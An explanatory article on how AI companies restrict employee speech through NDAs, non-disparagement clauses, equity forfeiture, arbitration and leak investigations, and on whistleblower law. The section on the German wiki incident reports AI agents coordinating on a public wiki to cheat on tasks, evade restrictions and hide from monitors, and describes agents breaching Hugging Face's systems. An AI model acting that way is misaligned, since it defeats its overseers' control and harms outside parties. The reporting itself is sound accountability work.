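# Employee disclosure restrictions and whistleblowing at AI companies, and their effect on trust and retention

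## What AI company staff know that outsiders do not

AI companies use contracts, internal limits on access to information, and leak investigations to restrict what employees tell others about their work. Some employees speak anyway, often because they believe the public or a government should know about a danger, and the company then has to decide how to treat them. The stakes are highest at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

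AI company staff see many things before outsiders do, and some that outsiders never see. For example, they use new models before the company releases them, and the company may never release them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes OpenAI on an internal model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced the mathematical result, and about two months later wrote that during internal use it had also observed "unwanted behavior that our existing deployment evaluations had not captured".

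Staff also see the results of safety tests, such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon, while outsiders mostly see what the company chooses to publish. Companies do publish unflattering results. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra, a model it unveiled in September 2026, found that the model's written reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than before. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, describes a worse, hypothetical case in which testers discover that a model gives extremely effective help with making a bioweapon once a user gets past its safeguards, and the company releases it anyway. The people who ran the test would know about the danger, but possibly nobody outside the company would.

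Frontier AI companies publish commitments on how they will test their models and manage dangerous ones. An employee who sees a team skip a test knows that the company has not kept its commitment, while an outsider can see little more than the published text. Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer who signed a 2024 open letter demanding a right to warn the public about AI risks, told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously the company took its commitments on safety evaluations. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, includes the remark in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

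Staff are also the first to hear when something goes wrong, and the public record of one 2026 incident shows how much more they can know than outsiders.

### The German wiki incident

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, though hardly anyone did by 2026. That spring, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser, and some of the agents began to write on the wiki. They first succeeded on 24 May, according to the dates in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on their tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits, and about half of the accounts had names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". When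 the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backup pages.

Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June. The editing stopped the next day, and OpenAI did not tell the public about it.

Outsiders uncovered the story, which came out on 4 September. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader who had moved into AI research, spent part of August searching the internet for signs of AI agents acting without authorisation. They found the wiki, wrote up the evidence with colleagues and shared the report with a news agency. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) also drew on two people familiar with the matter for information that the wiki's edit history could not provide. They said that OpenAI officials had learned of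 the incident weeks earlier and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with a different one. In July, OpenAI agents in a separate internal test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was posting newly found sites. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same fingerprints, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

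Reports differ on how long OpenAI had known. Nolan (2026) wrote in a later article, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, that the company reportedly knew for months, while Reuters' sources said weeks. The network addresses fit the longer figure, since 21 June to 4 September is almost eleven weeks. But a visit from an office network only shows that somebody at OpenAI looked at the site, not when the people who decide on disclosure heard about it. OpenAI's response gave no date.

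OpenAI explained its handling of the wiki incident in a statement of 5 September, which appears in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI wrote that it had historically treated misalignment, an AI system's failure to do what people intend, as a research question to write up in research publications, and that it considered the wiki incident similar to examples it had already shared. The Hugging Face breach had damaged another company's security, so OpenAI handled it as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. This explanation has some merit, since the industry had no standard for reporting such events, and OpenAI conceded that its own practice needed to expand. But the argument depends on OpenAI being right about which incidents are similar, and nobody outside the company could check that without knowing that the incident had happened.

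Lawmakers and outside researchers, who had a stronger claim to know than the general public, were also uninformed. On 10 August, dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. Neither company was as open as they had demanded, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August and did not mention the wiki, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026). Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had meanwhile been studying the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation. They had little chance of finding the wiki because OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*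 (2026) noted. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and Nolan puts the deadline at 15 days. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover events of this kind.

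On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and six reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour from the previous six months. It also began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Outsiders are therefore told more than they were in August, but OpenAI still chooses what to disclose.

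If anything, the wiki was an easy case for outsiders, because the agents wrote on a public website that recorded every edit. There is no such public record of a test result on a company server or of a model that only employees use. Without a subpoena or a break-in, outsiders will learn about those things from the company or from someone who works there.

### Leaks, whistleblowing and who hears them

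A leak occurs when someone gives non-public information to an outsider without the company's permission, whatever the motive. Whistleblowing occurs when an insider reports wrongdoing or serious danger to someone able to act on it. Retaliation occurs when an employer dismisses or otherwise harms an employee because of a report.

A disclosure can be a leak, whistleblowing, or both. An engineer who sends a newspaper the launch date of the next product has only leaked. If the engineer sends the newspaper proof that the company hid a dangerous test result, that is a leak and arguably also whistleblowing. Taking the same proof to the company's board is whistleblowing but not a leak.

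A lot depends on whom the employee tells. The closest recipients are managers and the board, who already have a right to the information and can halt a test or delay a release. They may also have the most reason to leave the matter alone. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look harder at the wider pattern of agent activity but had met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI said that claims that its legal team had discouraged the investigation were false.

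An employee can also go to a regulator, which has the legal power to demand documents from the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used that power around the start of October 2026, when he sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks, Nolan reported. But if a danger breaks no rule, a regulator may have nothing to enforce.

Outside evaluators are independent groups, such as METR, that a company lets examine its models or incidents. They have the technical skill to understand what an employee shows them, but they have no power over the company and need its goodwill. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that such groups have to weigh how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. Talking to outside experts without permission can also be dangerous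 for the employee. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three safety researchers whose dismissal by OpenAI became public in October 2026 had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, though they deny mishandling anything.

The remaining option is to go to the press or the public. Neither can order a company to do anything, but a company cannot easily ignore a published story. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged the wiki incident one day after Reuters reported it. However, LawAI points out that publicly disclosing a dangerous capability could make it easier for criminals or foreign powers to reproduce it, and that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies acquire their rivals' secrets by hiring away their staff.

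Employees' legal protection also depends on whom they tell. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI whom Nolan quotes, says California law generally protects employees who report to the government or inside the company, but does not protect those who go to private groups or the press. Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California.

### Pay in shares and employment at will

Two ordinary facts about these jobs give the company a hold over its staff before any question of secrecy arises.

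Much of the pay at AI companies comes as equity, meaning shares in the company or units that work like shares. Employees earn it in instalments over several years, a process called vesting, and those who leave early normally lose whatever has not yet vested. Employees at Google or Meta can usually sell vested shares without much difficulty because those companies' shares trade on the stock market. Staff at a privately held company can generally sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale, so they may hold valuable equity for years without being able to turn it into cash.

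Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years working on governance and safety. He refused to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, and believed that he had given up his vested equity by refusing. AIWI reports that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. After the press picked up the story, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, but Kokotajlo had no way of knowing that when he refused.

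LawAI observes that employees are free to turn down a restrictive contract and quit, but hardly anyone seriously considers it when filling in hiring forms, or when filling in departure forms with their vested equity at stake.

The other fact is that employment is at will by default in almost all of the United States. Either side can end the job at any time, and the employer does not have to give a reason. LawAI explains that no general federal statute protects whistleblowers at private companies, but separate statutes cover particular industries and subjects, such as railroad safety, and some states have their own protections. Courts also typically forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. This protection varies by state, and even an employee with a lawyer often cannot tell in advance whether a court would apply it.

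An American employer may dismiss someone for no reason, but not for an unlawful one, and an employee who suspects retaliation usually has to produce evidence of the real motive. That takes time and legal help, while salary and share vesting normally stop on the day of the dismissal.

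## Contracts that limit what staff may say

Most formal limits on what an AI company's employees may say come from agreements they sign when they join and leave. People tend to call all of these agreements NDAs, but some of their terms forbid speech, while others only attach a financial cost to it.

### What each term does

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, is a promise not to reveal non-public information, such as model designs, test results or product plans. Technology companies routinely ask new employees to sign one. It usually outlasts the job, and it can cover trade secrets for as long as they stay secret. If an employee breaks the agreement, the company can dismiss them, sue for damages, or ask a court to order them to stop disclosing the information.

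A non-disparagement clause bans criticism even when it rests on public facts. In an example quoted by Whistleblower Network News, Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who exposed OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, said a former employee might be in breach for telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was low-quality. The clause can last for life. The penalty for a breach depends on the contract. In the two best-documented cases, it was the loss of vested equity at OpenAI and a claim for $50,000 per remark at Meta.

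Some agreements also forbid signers from revealing that the agreement exists, for as long as it lasts and with the same penalty as for breaking its other terms. This makes the silence of former employees hard to interpret. If nobody who has left a company criticises it, a job applicant or a legislator may conclude that former employees had no complaints, and those who signed cannot correct that impression.

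Forfeiture of vested equity is a penalty that a company uses to enforce its other contract terms. A departing employee who refuses to sign the agreement, or signs and later breaks it, loses shares already earned. Whistleblower Network News describes non-disparagement agreements as widespread in the tech industry but says that putting vested equity at risk over one is unusual.

A privately held company can also exclude someone from its share sales, known as tender offers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that control over these sales gives a company great leverage, for instance to make an employee sign a broad NDA. Someone who is excluded still owns the shares but may be unable to sell them until the company goes public or reverses its decision. The threat of exclusion can therefore be nearly as strong as the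 threat of forfeiture, and the company can still truthfully say that it has never taken anyone's equity.

A forced arbitration clause requires employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The clause itself doesn't restrict what they may say, but if the company accuses them of breaking another term, the arbitrator decides the claim. The proceedings are usually private, the losing side has very limited grounds for appeal, and the clause can apply to disputes that arise many years after the job ends. If a former employee sues anyway, the company can ask the judge to send the case to arbitration.

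### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI combined several of these terms in one set of exit papers, which Piper made public on 17 May 2024. By her account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog that day, the agreement barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Leavers who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars.

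Later that month, a second Vox report described the process, drawing on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. OpenAI sent departing employees a separation letter, part of which the blogger Hasnain reproduces. Anyone with vested units had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep them. A release of claims is a promise not to sue, and employers commonly ask for one in exchange for severance pay, but OpenAI's agreement also contained the lifelong ban on criticism. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the former employees had only seven days before the termination documents expired.

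The threat was powerful partly because the former employee would have had to be the one to sue. A company that sues over a broken promise has to prove its case before it gets anything, but if it cancels the equity in its own records, the former employee has to take an opponent with far more money to court.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. Sayidali and colleagues describe this as a gamble because the law offered him little protection, though he eventually kept his equity. We can probably learn less from his case about the people who signed. They may have had debts, children or a visa to think about, and they were not allowed to explain their choice.

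OpenAI at first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, the company replied, "This statement reflects reality." About a day after the first article, chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said the company was already changing it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote, in a message that also leaked to Vox.

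The leadership's claim not to have known is hard to reconcile with the documents. Vox obtained company papers signed by Altman and Kwon, and Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. The letter was short and stated the condition in plain language, and the condition had been in use for about five years. The signatures do not prove that either man understood the terms, since executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely.

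In a memo of 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed its departure papers, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. The company also said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now. In a statement reproduced by Quartz, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual.

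In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, so some remained bound. OpenAI could have freed them too by waiving its right to their silence while keeping its promise not to criticise them. People who obtain a mutual clause have often negotiated their exit, so the exception may well have applied to senior staff who knew a lot.

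The release also left confidentiality agreements in place. On 4 June, less than two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their open letter on the right to warn, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". A former employee could now say that OpenAI was careless about safety, but could not safely describe the internal test result behind that opinion.

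### The complaint to the SEC

Some insiders thought OpenAI's agreements had been illegal from the start. In summer 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. In a letter dated 1 July, the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, was asked to enforce the agency's rules against NDAs that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

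SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. Sayidali and colleagues stress that imposing a silencing agreement breaks the rule even if it silences nobody. Employees can therefore report the contract itself, rather than having to speak out first and defend themselves afterwards. They can report it anonymously if a lawyer represents them, and the SEC can fine the company and make it rewrite its agreements. The SEC has used the rule against a privately held company, so OpenAI's private ownership was no obstacle.

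The SEC enforces the rule. It brought 32 cases over efforts to impede reporting between the start of its whistleblower programme in 2011 and November 2024, including 11 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *GAO Report Highlights Federal Protections for Whistleblowers*. The largest penalty was $18 million, which would be a small sum for a frontier AI company. An order to notify every former employee that an agreement was unlawful might matter more than the fine.

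In a letter to Altman following up the complaint, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new versions. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He wanted answers by 15 August 2024. The question about permission matters because a rule that staff must ask their employer before talking to a regulator would discourage them from doing so.

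There is no public sign that the SEC acted on the complaint. The agency normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it investigated the agreements and found nothing to punish or never opened a case. The complaint therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's old terms broke the rule.

### Anthropic's renunciation and Meta's arbitration

Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Like OpenAI's promise, this step was voluntary and does not affect confidentiality agreements. Bullock and Arnold (2025) observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed the company to propose such terms, and that any other frontier AI company could propose similar ones in future. Anthropic's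 step did not change the law either.

Meta, by contrast, has enforced a clause that it obtained in 2017 from Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. Her dispute is about a social media company's conduct, not AI safety, but Meta is also a frontier AI company, and the case provides an unusually detailed public record of enforcement. Much of that record comes from her own lawsuit, so it is one-sided except on the wording of the contract, for which it is reliable.

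Facebook dismissed Wynn-Williams in August 2017, and she signed a severance agreement two weeks later. *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026) quotes a clause in the agreement that bars her from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its officers, its products or her departure. The clause has no end date, and it allows good-faith opinions in the course of later work only if they are not disparaging. The agreement also requires disputes to go to arbitration.

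The two sides disagree about how freely she signed. Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she signed under duress, because Facebook made her health coverage and the repayment of more than $300,000 in business expenses depend on her signing. If that is right, part of what Facebook offered her was money it already owed. She also lost unvested equity when she was dismissed, but that is ordinary when an employee leaves, unlike the forfeiture that OpenAI threatened.

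In March 2025, four days before the US release of *Careless People*, a memoir critical of Meta's leadership by former employee Sarah Wynn-Williams, Meta filed for emergency arbitration. The arbitrator held a hearing without her, and she says Meta sent the notice to an email address that no longer worked. On 12 March he barred her from promoting the book or making disparaging comments, and told her to retract earlier comments where she could. The order applies whether or not she believes her statements are true. Insurance Journal (2025) reported his reasoning that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss".

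The arbitrator could not stop the book, because the publishers had never signed the agreement. It became a bestseller, but she cannot defend it, explain it or answer Meta's criticisms. By her account, the arbitrator later suggested that she could not hold informal discussions with legislators, since they might repeat the book's claims. She did testify formally before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025.

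Meta seeks $50,000 for each breach of the clause, so sixteen breaches would cost her more than the whole payout. It has also asked for $1,500 for each alleged violation of the arbitrator's order and for any income from the events concerned. She says in her complaint that Meta representatives photographed her public appearances. At the Hay Festival in Wales in May 2026, she sat on a panel without speaking, partly in protest and partly because she feared another claim. Twelve days later, Meta asked for further sanctions over the event. Meta says she entered the agreement voluntarily, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta believes she broke it with a book full of inaccuracies.

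Sarah Wynn-Williams sued in a federal court in California in June 2026, asking it to lift the order. The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October. In late November she said in a London lecture that she still could not discuss her case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). By then the order, which an emergency arbitrator had made in a few days without hearing from her, had restricted her for more than twenty months. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her on the effect: "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them."

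### What the contracts say in 2026

AI companies do not generally publish the agreements that ordinary staff sign. Outsiders know about current terms mostly from company promises, leaks and lawsuits, and what they know varies a lot between companies.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers, and Anthropic said it would stop using them in severance agreements. The Future of Life Institute's record, which runs to late 2025, lists no later dispute over such clauses at either company. This is mildly reassuring, but if a clause also forbade people to mention it, no dispute would arise until somebody broke it.

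Meta told its shareholders in 2022 that it did not require staff to sign "employment agreements" with non-disparagement clauses that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams says she relied on this statement when she decided to publish. But the statement does not clearly cover severance agreements, and her clause was in one. Nor would "workplace conduct" obviously include product safety.

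Even less is publicly known about the agreements at Google DeepMind and xAI. The Future of Life Institute lists dismissals and disputes at Google and a leak at xAI, but gives no wording from either company's exit agreements. Google DeepMind staff were among those who complained about broad confidentiality agreements in 2024, so the company evidently had them. It is unclear whether either company also asks departing staff not to criticise it.

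### Terms that the law already voids

US law overrides some of these promises, but each law tends to protect only disclosures about one subject or to one kind of listener. Rule 21F-17, for example, protects reports to the SEC about securities violations. An employee worried about a dangerous model could rely on the rule only if the danger was connected to something like misleading investors.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal law, protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal or state agency to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer could therefore give investigators a secret test report that pointed to fraud without becoming liable for revealing a trade secret. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, and it probably would not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

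US labour law also restricts severance agreements. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces employees' right to organise and to discuss their working conditions, ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a July 2025 guide for tech workers, still cites the decision but warns that it does not give anyone blanket permission to ignore an NDA. The Future of Life Institute reports that the board has also found Meta's overbroad clauses illegal.

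The *McLaren Macomb* decision has less support than it did in 2023. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the board's broader reasoning, and in February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance for its offices to apply the decision widely. That spring, KQED described federal labour enforcement as "up in the air" because of the Trump administration's cuts. An employee in 2026 could cite the decision, but the board may not enforce it vigorously.

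The decision also leaves supervisors unprotected, because the underlying statute does not cover them. At an AI company, a research engineer is likely to have the statute's protection, but the head of a safety team may not. In her complaint that her clauses were unfair labour practices, Wynn-Williams repeatedly mentions that she could not hire staff or approve budgets on her own judgment, presumably to show that she was not a supervisor.

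State law can be stronger. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, bans terms in separation agreements that prohibit disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace, and makes such terms unenforceable. Unlike Rule 21F-17, it is not limited to disclosures to a particular agency. But it covers only information about unlawful acts, and much of what worries AI company staff is legal.

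Federal law also limits arbitration clauses. The Ending Forced Arbitration Act lets people take sexual harassment and assault disputes to court even if they had earlier agreed to arbitrate. Wynn-Williams relies on it because her book alleges harassment by her supervisor, whom the company's 2017 investigation cleared. An engineer whose dispute was only about model safety could not use the Act.

Bullock and Arnold think there is some chance that a court would refuse, under state law, to enforce a contract against a genuine whistleblower even where no statute applies. They add that the threat of a lawsuit could still discourage people who would eventually win. An audit report to Congress, GAO (2026), supports their point about deterrence. As Sayidali and colleagues summarise it, sweeping NDAs deter reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know this.

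The main weakness of laws that only void a term is that a company loses little by writing an invalid clause. At worst, a court ignores the clause, and until then most people will obey it. Rule 21F-17 changes the incentive because the company can be fined for the clause itself.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025, would bar companies from using contracts to waive the rights it creates and from forcing disputes about those rights into arbitration. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues support the proposals but want them to make the silencing agreement itself a violation, as Rule 21F-17 does, and to state expressly that taking back equity is unlawful retaliation. The second change is aimed at Kokotajlo's situation, because a court might otherwise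 decide that shares in a private company are too speculative in value to compensate.

Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, also plans to restrict NDAs. In late November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was bringing forward changes to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone they choose, even if they have signed an NDA. As announced, the changes would not help an engineer worried about a dangerous model. Bot Mutiny reports that Wynn-Williams welcomed the proposal but asked for a general and retrospective ban on NDAs that would also free AI insiders to speak.

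### Does the case for secrecy also cover criticism?

Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a competitor that learned the methods could avoid much of the cost. Even Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger whistleblower protection, accept that this interest is legitimate. Confidentiality also matters for safety, because an AI company would be dangerous if it could not keep its models, or the ways past their safeguards, out of the wrong hands.

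These reasons support confidentiality agreements, perhaps even strict ones with an exception for reports to the government, but they provide very little support for non-disparagement clauses. A former employee who reveals a training method has already broken the confidentiality agreement, so the only additional speech a non-disparagement clause restricts is criticism that reveals no secret. A company does not need the clause to deal with lies either, since it can sue for defamation. Wynn-Williams points out that Meta has called her book false and defamatory but has never sued her for defamation, where truth would be a complete defence.

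A former employee's opinion can be informative without disclosing anything specific. When a former safety researcher says "I would not trust this company with a more powerful model", listeners reasonably infer that the researcher saw something. A company could fairly argue that this blurs the line between opinion and secret. But the inference is also why such statements are useful to the public, and it would be odd to forbid them for being informative when they give a competitor nothing to copy.

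A more serious defence is that severance is a bargain in which the company pays money it does not owe, the leaver agrees not to criticise it publicly, and both avoid years of public argument. Some people would rather have the payment than the right to complain, and a ban on these agreements might leave them with less. Such bargains can be fair, especially when both sides make the same promise and each has a lawyer and time to consider the terms.

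OpenAI asked people to sign in order to keep equity they had already earned, so its agreement was not a bargain of that kind. Meta's is closer, because it included a payout and the clause bound both sides. Yet in March 2025, two days before the arbitrator's order, Meta's spokesman wrote publicly that Wynn-Williams had been "fired for poor performance and toxic behavior". Meta might answer that she had broken the agreement first. But she has spent more than a year under an order enforcing her side of the agreement, while Meta has continued to criticise her.

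Even a fair agreement not to criticise an employer affects people who have no say in it. Other people lose little when an engineer sells the right to criticise an office furniture company. But when the engineer has seen how a frontier AI company handles dangerous models, legislators and the public lose a warning they might have wanted, and neither party to the contract has any reason to take that loss into account.

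## Access limits and leak investigations inside companies

Companies can limit what employees learn, in addition to using contracts to limit what they disclose. AI companies restrict which files and projects each person can see, and they record who opens what. These records help them catch thieves and spies, and also work out who has been talking to a journalist.

### How companies limit and track access

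Under need-to-know access, staff may see only the information their task requires. A company can enforce this with software permissions, so that an engineer who works on a chatbot's voice cannot open the results of a bioweapons test. Alternatively, it can leave the files open and tell staff that opening them without a reason is misconduct. This is cheaper to run but riskier for staff, who can break the rule by clicking on a link.

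A company may restrict its most sensitive projects to selected staff. OpenAI does this through "tenting", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. Only people "read into" a project can see its code and data or join conversations about it. While OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Tenting also limits who can notice a problem. If nobody on a safety team has clearance, the only people who know about a bad test result may be those trying to release the model.

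Access logs record which account opened or copied a file, and when. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists detailed logging among its protections for unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The company also encrypts them and uses multi-party approval, so one person cannot grant access alone.

Employers can also monitor work devices. Software on a laptop can record when someone prints a file, copies it to a USB stick or uploads it to a personal account, and the company can read messages on its own systems. OpenAI advertised for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* to write rules that detect "access abuse" and theft of intellectual property, and to supply evidence to the human resources and legal departments. In a security document for its programme with national governments, OpenAI promises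 "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models.

A company can trace a leaked memo by sending each employee a slightly different copy, for example by varying whether one or two spaces follow each full stop. Ten full stops allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, enough for every employee of a medium-sized company to get a unique copy. If a newspaper prints a photograph of the memo, the company can match the spacing to the recipient. The method fails if the journalist only paraphrases the memo, and it identifies the wrong person if the recipient forwarded it to a colleague who leaked it.

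### Crackdowns at Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google used to let employees open nearly any internal document. It changed its data security policy in October 2018, and in May 2019 its top lawyer, Kent Walker, emailed all staff a warning that they could be fired for opening "need to know" documents without permission. After a reporter asked about the email, Walker clarified that Google typically fired people only for intentional violations, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees*. Google had no consistent standard for the "need to know" label and some documents were labeled incorrectly, as Boing Boing pointed out, so an employee could break the rule unintentionally.

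Walker defended the new approach in a staff newsletter on 14 November 2019. He argued that Google had outgrown its old openness and that it was hard to give more than 100,000 people "the full context on everything" (Fortune, 2019). An engineering manager called the note "arrogant and infantilising" and said the policy denied staff a form of trust that motivated them to work there (TechCentral). Eleven days after the note, Google dismissed four employees, saying they had violated its data security policies. Critics called the dismissals retaliation for protesting (De Vynck, Bergen and Gallagher, 2019, *Google Fires 4 Employees for Violating Data Security*).

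OpenAI began tightening access in the summer of 2024 and sped up the effort in early 2025. It introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, vetted staff more closely and moved some technology to computers with no internet connection. Other internal systems could not reach outside networks without explicit approval. One person told the Financial Times that under tenting, the practice of compartmentalizing projects, "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later began giving people access to individual projects as they needed it. SiliconANGLE reports that tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development.

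The release of a rival model by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in January 2025 reportedly sped up OpenAI's changes. OpenAI believed that DeepSeek had used distillation, training a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. But distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, which any customer can obtain, so keeping OpenAI's engineers out of each other's projects would not have prevented it. The episode may still have convinced OpenAI that Chinese competitors were determined to copy its work, which would be a reason to guard against other methods too.

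Meta took a more public approach. In January 2025 it warned staff in a memo that it would dismiss leakers, and in February it confirmed dismissing about 20 people for sharing confidential information outside the company. A spokesperson told Quartz that the ban on sharing such information applied "no matter the intent" and that Meta expected to dismiss more people. Meta did not say what the 20 had leaked or to whom.

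At its staff meetings, Meta also stopped letting employees vote on which questions to put to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and comment in a side chat during live presentations. "Everything I say leaks. And it sucks, right?" Zuckerberg told staff. The chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said in February that people seemed to think a leak would pressure Meta to change things, but that "the opposite is more likely".

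### How a leak investigation works

When a news site publishes confidential details about an unreleased model, such as its launch date and a sentence from an internal memo, the company's security team first looks for files, messages and meetings that contained them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a February 2026 report that OpenAI has partly automated this step. According to the report, its security team gives the article to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system finds where the published information appeared and shows who had access to it there. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

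The access log for a leaked memo gives investigators a list of everyone who opened it, but the leaker may not be on that list, because they could have heard about the memo over lunch.

After several leaks, investigators can look for people who had access to all the leaked material. This can cast suspicion on innocent people whose work required that access. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and three documents leak, each of which 100 people had opened. If people opened documents at random, the expected number who had opened all three would be only 0.25 (2,000 × 0.05³), so a name on all three lists would look incriminating. But what people open depends on their work. Thirty colleagues on the same project might all have read the three files, and a safety researcher who reviews many projects could appear on many such lists.

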